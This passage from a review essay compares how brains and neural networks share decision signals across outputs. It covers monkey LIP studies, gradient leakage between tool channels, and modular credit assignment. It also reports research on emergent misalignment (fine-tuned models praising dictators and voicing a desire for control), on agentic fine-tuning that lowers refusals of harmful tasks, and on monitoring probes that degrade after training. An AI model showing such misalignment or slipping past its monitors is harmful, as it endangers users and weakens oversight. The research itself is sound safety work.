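The researchers also compared their results with those of a vibration experiment in which people pressed buttons. The left intraparietal sulcus and left dorsal premotor cortex carried decision information in both experiments, which they take as evidence that the signal is at least partly independent of the sense involved. In the stricter of two analyses, the overlap in the premotor cortex was only six voxels (small cubes of brain tissue, here two millimetres wide), without correction for the number of places searched. The overlap also doesn't establish a common code, because each classifier was trained and tested on a single sense. A test of cross-condition generalization would train a classifier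 on lights and test it on vibrations.

The timing of the decision signal is also uncertain. In a control analysis, the classifier could decode which button people would press from left motor cortex activity assigned to the decision phase, although people could not have known the button at that point. Activity from later in the trial had probably leaked in, because the scanner measures slow changes in blood flow. Leakage of the button press can't explain the decision signal, because the buttons were balanced between "higher" and "lower", and a further analysis that enforced this balance gave similar results. But some of the decision signal could still come from after the decision phase.

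Esmeyer and colleagues propose that the brain stores a decision in movement areas whenever it knows in advance which effector it will use. The premotor recordings in monkeys are evidence against this as a general rule, since those animals always answered with an arm and their premotor neurons showed no sign of the colour judgement. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier studies that found stimulus signals in this area had used touch, while those that found none had used vision. That can't reconcile the monkey and human results, because the people in the scanner were also doing a visual task, judging lights. The difference may be due to the species, the tasks, or the scanner, which pools the activity of many neurons with the input they receive.

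### Decisions about what something is

LIP provides the best evidence for a decision signal that exists before a movement is chosen. Bennur and Gold (2011), in *Distinct Representations of a Perceptual Decision and the Associated Oculomotor Plan*, had monkeys judge the direction of moving dots and look at a target whose colour stood for that direction. The monkeys found out before, during or after the motion where each colour was. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, LIP neurons signalled the perceived direction even before the monkeys could know where to look.

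The signal also behaved like part of a decision, not just a record of the image. Bennur and Gold (2010) report in a conference abstract, *Neurons in area LIP encode perceptual decisions*, that the signal varied with the strength of the motion and that errors affected it more than they affected the neurons' other responses. Errors should have made little difference if the signal had reflected only the dots on the screen.

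However, the monkeys had first learned the task with targets in known places, where motion in one direction always called for an eye movement in that direction. LIP may have kept preparing that movement because of this training. Horwitz and colleagues found a related signal in the superior colliculus, another area that controls eye movements. Before the targets appeared, the activity of neurons there predicted which direction the monkey would report, and the researchers thought the brain might be storing the judgement as a place to look. Such a signal would come before the movement but would still be specific to one effector, the eyes.

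David Freedman's laboratory avoided this by having monkeys answer with a hand while recording from the eye area. The monkeys sorted directions of motion into two arbitrary categories, then judged whether a second stimulus belonged to the same category as the first. LIP neurons signalled the first stimulus's category before the second appeared. The monkey could not yet know the right response, which depended on the second stimulus, so the signal can't have been a plan to move the hand.

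Some signals in these experiments are less clearly abstract. In *Sequential sensory and decision processing in posterior parietal cortex*, also from Freedman's laboratory, monkeys released a lever when a stimulus matched an earlier one in position, colour and motion. LIP neurons signalled both what the stimulus was and whether it matched. A match always meant releasing the lever, so the match signal could equally reflect the coming hand movement.

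The laboratory also silenced LIP, and Esmeyer and colleagues recount that the monkeys then did worse in several decision tasks, whichever movement they used to respond. This is the strongest evidence that LIP matters for more than eye movements, and it seems to conflict with Kubanek and colleagues' result. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. Choosing between two places is close to choosing a movement, whereas sorting patterns requires the animal to evaluate what it sees. If silencing LIP impairs that evaluation, every kind of response will suffer, even if the brain then decides separately for each effector. An effect on both eye and hand responses therefore shows that they share something, which could be the evidence rather than the decision.

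Signals in LIP during a judgement reported by hand might also arise because the eye-movement system is involved in the judgement. *Perceptual decisions interfere more with eye movements than with reach movements* found that making a visual judgement interfered with starting eye movements but not reaches, even when neither movement was used to report the judgement.

### One judgement, two reports

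*Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, a September 2026 preprint by Zylberberg and Shadlen, comes closest to giving one decision two separate outputs. Zylberberg and Shadlen trained two monkeys to look at a blue target as soon as they had judged the direction of moving dots, which showed when they had decided. The monkeys reported the direction only later, after following a point back to the centre, by looking at one of two red targets.

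A standard model of such judgements adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a limit. In its simplest form,

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+kC+\text{noise},\qquad\text{stop when }|x_t|\ge B$$

where $C$ is the strength of the motion, with its sign giving the direction, and $k$ sets how fast evidence builds up. The sign of $x$ at the end gives the answer, and the time taken to reach $B$ gives the moment of decision. A more elaborate version of this model explained both reports well, while a model in which the monkeys stopped at a predetermined deadline did much worse. Both reports therefore seem to come from one process.

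In 3,566 LIP neurons, the two reports nevertheless had separate codes. The cosine between the direction that predicted the moment of decision and the direction that predicted its content averaged 0.014 in one monkey and 0.017 in the other. The two signals were still related, since random changes in the content signal predicted later changes in the timing signal, more strongly as the decision developed. This relationship could have been missed from the cosines alone.

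Both reports used the eyes, so the experiment does not compare eye with hand. The reports also conveyed different things, and directions for "now" and "left" could well differ even if a single movement reported both. The experiment also leaves open whether one signal drives the other, since a third source could influence the content signal first and the timing signal slightly later.

### Reading a signal and finding what depends on it

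A brain region can carry a choice signal for two effectors but matter for the choices of only one, so recordings alone can't establish which outputs use the signal. Christopoulos and colleagues cite a recording study in which LIP neurons signalled how desirable one option was relative to another, whether the monkey was going to choose by eye or by hand, though the signal was at least twice as strong for the eyes. When Kubanek and colleagues silenced LIP, only choices by eye shifted, even though the signal could reasonably have been called a shared decision variable from the recordings.

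The demonstration is imperfect because the recordings and the silencing came from different tasks, one about value and the other about which target appeared first. In the free-choice task, silencing LIP also shifted hand choices, by a third to a half as much as eye choices. A stricter experiment would record the signal and silence the area in the same animals and the same task, with eye and hand trials equally difficult.

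A negative result from silencing needs caution too. The drug reached only one side of the brain, and other areas may have compensated. In one experiment that Christopoulos and colleagues cite, silencing LIP had no effect on judgements of moving dots, although LIP neurons are well known to track the evidence in that task. Their activity may only reflect a decision made elsewhere, or other areas could have made the decision without them.

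## How training one output channel changes another

Training changes the connections in a network, whereas silencing a brain area or steering a hidden state leaves them as they were. When a developer fine-tunes an agent on one tool, the update usually alters weights that also produce its replies and its calls to every other tool. Further training on one channel may therefore change another, even if the two currently work separately.

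### A leak worked out by hand

Suppose a network has two outputs, a score for making an email call and a score for making a payment. Both use the same layer of weights $W$:

$$f_k(x)=u_k\cdot Wx$$

Here $x$ is the input to the layer and $u_k$ holds the weights that belong to output $k$ alone. Training on the email output at input $x$ produces an error signal $g$, the slope of the loss with respect to $f_1$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the common layer to

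$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,g\,u_1x^\top$$

The payment output uses the same $W$, so its score at another input $x'$ changes too:

$$\Delta f_2(x')=-\eta\,g\,(u_1\cdot u_2)(x\cdot x')$$

With $\eta=0.1$, $g=1$, $u_1\cdot u_2=0.6$ and $x\cdot x'=0.5$, the payment score falls by 0.03. If $u_1$ and $x$ have length one, the email score at $x$ falls by 0.1, so the score of the untrained payment channel changes by 30% as much as that of the trained email channel.

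The leak is zero if the two outputs' weights are at right angles, if the two inputs are at right angles, or if the error signal is zero. It is also zero if training leaves $W$ alone and adjusts only $u_1$. In a deep network the same result holds approximately for small steps, with one dot product over all the common weights:

$$\Delta f_2(x')\approx-\eta\,g\;\nabla f_1(x)\cdot\nabla f_2(x')$$

A leak shows that two channels share parameters, but they may not share a decision variable. In the toy network with separate axes, the email states were $(d,0,1)$ and the payment states were $(0,d,-1)$, so the dot product of an email state and a payment state is $-1$ whatever the two decisions are. A training step on one email request therefore moves every payment score by the same amount, including the scores for payments the agent would have withheld, even though the two decisions share no axis.

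A better test is to train on email requests where the agent should call, pushing the score up, and on requests where it should not, pushing the score down. If the tools have separate axes, the constant parts cancel and the payment scores don't change. If both tools use the common code $(d,t)$, the same training raises the score for payments the agent would make and lowers it for those it would withhold. With the values of $\eta$, $g$ and $u_1\cdot u_2$ above, each change is 0.12.

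The absence of a leak is also weak evidence that the two outputs use separate decisions, because training that changes only $u_1$ has no effect on payments even if both outputs read a single decision from $Wx$.

### Learning rules that keep decisions apart

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, worked out what it would take to change one decision without disturbing others. They treat an agent's policy as a set of functions, one per action. Each function makes a bid in the current situation, and a fixed rule selects an action from the bids. The functions are independently modifiable if, after a training update,

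$$I(m_k':m_j'\mid \text{run},\,m)=0$$

up to a constant. Here $m$ stands for the functions before the update, $m_k'$ and $m_j'$ are two of them afterwards, and "run" is the record of what the agent just did. $I$ measures how much knowing one function would shorten the shortest program that produces the other.

The condition fails if the functions share weights, for the reason just derived. Separate weights are not enough, though, because the training signals can still be linked. Many methods turn bids into probabilities by dividing by a sum over all the actions:

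$$p_k=\frac{e^{b_k}}{\sum_j e^{b_j}},\qquad \frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial b_k}=\begin{cases}1-p_k & k=a\\ -p_k & k\neq a\end{cases}$$

When three actions are equally likely, rewarding one raises its score twice as much as it lowers each of the others. Chang and colleagues prove that all policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, fail their criterion because each action's probability depends on a sum over all the actions' scores. Methods that learn from the total reward over several steps also fail, because that total is part of the training signal for every decision along the way. Methods that learn from one step at a time pass, as long as no two situations in a run lead to the same next situation.

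Their main example of an algorithm that passes is the cloned Vickrey society, which they had introduced in 2020. Each action has its own network, and the networks compete in an auction at every step. The winner $i$ receives the reward $r$ plus the discounted highest bid in the next situation $s'$, and pays the second-highest bid in the current situation $s$:

$$\text{utility}_i=r+\gamma\max_k b_k(s')-\max_{j\ne i}b_j(s)$$

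The losers receive nothing. A winner's own bid doesn't set the price, so it does best by bidding what the action is worth. Each action's feedback then comes from a single step and isn't linked to the other actions by a sum over all the bids.

In one experiment, an agent first learned the sequence A, B, C and then had to learn A, B, D. The auction method adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action was also slower than the auction, so separate networks didn't account for the whole advantage. In that version, the first two decisions, which were already right, became wrong and had to be relearned.

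A second experiment had a different result. Agents learned one task, then another, and then returned to the first. The auction was more than ten times as efficient as PPO at relearning the first task, but PPO with separate networks did just as well, so the separate weights seem to explain most of the gain. These were tiny problems with a handful of actions, and the guarantee covers only one update at a time.

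A language-model agent meets neither condition, because the same weights produce every tool call and the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one. Giving each tool its own network would remove the shared weights, but it would also lose the main convenience of such agents, which is that they can use a new tool described in a few lines of text.

### From insecure code to chat

In the best-known case among language models, training on code changed how the models behaved in conversation. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then gave malicious answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions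 and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Code and chat are both text, so they are separate channels only in a loose sense. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared, so the code tokens alone can't explain the change in chat.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They also found it after using reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. That reward also changed the model's chain of thought, in which it sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy". Researchers have also reported that penalizing final outputs changes the written reasoning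 that the same weights produce.

Training in one channel can also improve behavior in another. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and briefly retrained it on correct health advice. Misaligned chat answers fell to 0.5%. Retraining on about 120 examples of secure code instead reduced them to 0.1%. However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so a low rate of misaligned chat answers does not guarantee that a model behaves well in other channels.

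### A direction common to several misaligned models

If different kinds of bad training strengthen the same internal variable, that variable might explain why the damage spreads. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after such training. One feature, which responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models, where steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

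According to Nadaf, Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed the average difference between the hidden states of a misaligned model and those of the model it was trained from. Removing that direction at every layer cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models fine-tuned on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%. However, all the models were versions of one original, so they started with the same internal representations, which makes a common direction easier to find.

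In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested whether the same attention heads are responsible for emergent misalignment in different models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. In each model, they ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the hidden state towards that model's misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models, compared with about 0.001 expected from random rankings.

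They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones. The effect is clear for finance and sports and modest for medicine, based on nine prompts with 16 answers each. The overlap between models is also less surprising than it looks from the 0.001, because some heads just below the measured layer may strongly influence almost any direction there.

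Nadaf isolated the suspected variable before any harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and derived a small set of directions from the differences in the hidden states. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the derived directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

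Removing the directions also reduced the model's score for learning the bad advice itself from 0.902 to zero, so it may have prevented the model from learning the advice at all, or from representing a bad character. Removing them from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so other routes may also contribute.

### Is there a persona behind the leak?

Nadaf's measurements of the first training step help show how specific the leak is. He computed how far that step would move the model towards misaligned answers to unrelated questions, depending on the dataset. This is the deep-network version of the dot product in the toy derivation. The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0000029 for a random update, but it was 0.0233 for harmless chat and 0.0316 for insecure code whose answers no longer matched the requests. Almost any training on text affects those answers,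 and the harmful data did not have the largest effect.

He compared training on the same code with and without the educational framing. Insecure code without the framing pushed the models harder towards misalignment, by about 7% of the effect common to both. This difference did not show in the models' answers. After 375 steps, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned for insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version, the reverse of the order that Betley and colleagues found.

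Researchers disagree about the explanation. On the persona account, bad answers are evidence about who is speaking, and the model becomes more like a character who would give them in all its outputs. Minegishi and colleagues, whose work Nadaf discusses, propose that training one feature also changes features stored along nearby directions, with no persona involved. Wyse and colleagues attribute the effect to closer instruction-following combined with a perception of hostile intent. The title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes it as an erosion of earlier safety training. Erosion can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues found high misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

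Researchers also disagree about what happens when developers act on the persona direction during training. Drake and Eberstadt, cited by Nadaf, found that steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from this direction raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, though the 51% comes from a single training run. Removing the direction lowered misalignment in two models. They suggest that training compensates for the constant push of steering.

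Even on the persona account, the models share something more like a disposition than a decision. A model that gives malicious answers 40% of the time gives acceptable ones the rest of the time, so a stronger persona feature does not determine what it will do on a particular request. In Wang and colleagues' tests, different training data also produced different faults. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. No single feature reproduced any model's full pattern of faults.

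### Agents trained on harmless tasks

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned five models on ordinary web-browsing or programming tasks. The table shows how often the models carried out and refused harmful tasks of the same kind, before and after training.

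| Model and task | Carried out | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
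| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model carried out more harmful tasks after training. Hahm and colleagues describe this as a loss of safety, but part of the increase comes from greater skill. Before training, Qwen neither refused nor completed about 83% of the harmful web tasks. After training, it refused more often but completed four times as many, so fewer refusals can't explain the increase. Llama's refusals of web tasks fell by 24 percentage points and its completions rose by 38, so at least 14 points of the rise came from greater skill, assuming no run counted as both a refusal and a completion.

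In most of the models, the fall in refusals is a real side effect of the training, since none of the training data concerned harmful requests. Its size is uncertain because the paper reports a refusal rate of 7.9% for the fine-tuned Llama web agent in one comparison and 0% in another.

Much of the change may be at or near the first word of the reply. Before training, all of Llama's refusals of web tasks began with "I cannot". After training, the model gave much more probability to words that start a task. When Hahm and colleagues forced the trained model to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, though its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. The same opening raised refusals of harmful programming tasks only from 2.6% to 11.1%, so in that setting the model could write "I can't" and still continue with the task.

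Agents that no longer refused still carried information about harm inside the network. Probe scores remained high on words such as "hacking tools" but were low at the last token before the reply. Steering along the probe's direction at that token raised refusals of harmful web tasks from 0% to 95.9%, but also caused refusals of some harmless ones. This fits the earlier comparisons of chat with tool use, in which recognition of harm carried over better than refusal did.

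The effects of training can also spread to situations that look little like the training tasks. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic tool-use records raised the rate at which the model leaked information in a test scenario from 4.6% to about 24%. Filtering the records made no meaningful difference, and records generated to be harmless from the start still raised the rate to 15.5%. The models showed no scheming in other tests, so they had not become more prone to misbehaviour in general. Training effects spread in the same way from text to tools in Nawal and colleagues' pilot, where training on written refusals reduced harmful tool calls.

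### Keeping motor training out of a robot's backbone

In robot models, a designer can keep the training of an action expert from changing the backbone by blocking corrections at the boundary between the two. A new action expert starts with random weights, so its early errors send large, unhelpful corrections into a backbone that already handles images and language. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, called knowledge insulation, that stops these corrections at the boundary. The paper comes from Physical Intelligence, the company that developed $\pi_{0.5}$.

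During training, what the expert reads from the backbone passes through a stop-gradient operator, written sg. As *FineART* (2026) sets out, the operator changes nothing when the network computes an action and blocks the error signal when the network learns:

$$\mathrm{sg}(z)=z,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{sg}(z)}{\partial z}=0$$

The gradient of the motor loss with respect to the backbone's weights is then exactly zero. In the toy derivation, this corresponds to training $u_1$ while keeping $W$ fixed.

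A backbone that learned nothing about movement would be little use to the expert. When Driess and colleagues froze the backbone completely, the robot scored 0% on the shirt-folding task. They therefore train the backbone to predict the same movements as discrete tokens, alongside ordinary image and text tasks, while the expert learns to produce continuous movements. When the robot is in use, only the expert drives the arm.

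The earlier model $\pi_0$, which lets motor gradients through and has no token training, needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to clear a table about as well. It also followed instructions less well, and in one case picked up a piece of rubbish when told to take a spoon. The insulated model needs about 20% more computation per training step, but less in total because it learns faster. It did worse on one set of long simulated tasks, with 85.8% success against 94.5% for OpenVLA-OFT.

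The speed gain probably comes more from the token training than from the insulation, because $\pi_0$-FAST, which learns only from tokens, trained just as quickly. The effect of insulation is clearest in a task where the robot put household items in a drawer. A version with the same token training but no insulation had trouble following instructions on that task. On the table-clearing task, the same version followed instructions well as long as its training included ordinary images and text. Insulation is therefore one of two ways to protect the backbone, and its benefit depends on the task.

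Later models have adopted insulation for the same reason. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, uses it to preserve its ability to understand instructions and recognize rare instruments. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists the method among current design refinements.

Insulation blocks only the motor gradient from the expert to the backbone. Training on action tokens still changes the backbone and can still alter how the model handles language. Any change in the backbone also alters what the expert receives. The language and motor outputs can still depend on a common decision, because the expert can read a goal from the backbone without having trained it.

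### Whether an old probe still works

Training can also weaken a probe used for monitoring, whether or not the channels share a decision. A probe fitted before training reads a fixed direction $w$. If the network later stores the same signal along a direction rotated by an angle $\theta$, the probe measures only $\cos\theta$ of the original separation between the two classes, which is 87% at 30 degrees and zero at 90 degrees.

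In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to detect harmful requests in four base models. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction between harmful and harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set.

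*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes matched to a model still in training fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further steps. Rotating the hidden states back recovered about half of the lost performance, and a more complex correction recovered the rest, so the information was still there in a different form. Tsatsos's base models had finished their original training, which may be why his probes lasted. Since either outcome is possible, whoever runs a monitor has to test the probe on the updated model.

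Accuracy on harmful requests is the easier part of that test, because the requests don't change when the model does. A probe can still recognise them after the model has stopped refusing them, as happened in Hahm and colleagues' agents. Tsatsos's probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. If the monitor is supposed to read a decision, the operator also has to collect new labels and repeat the steering experiment on the updated model.
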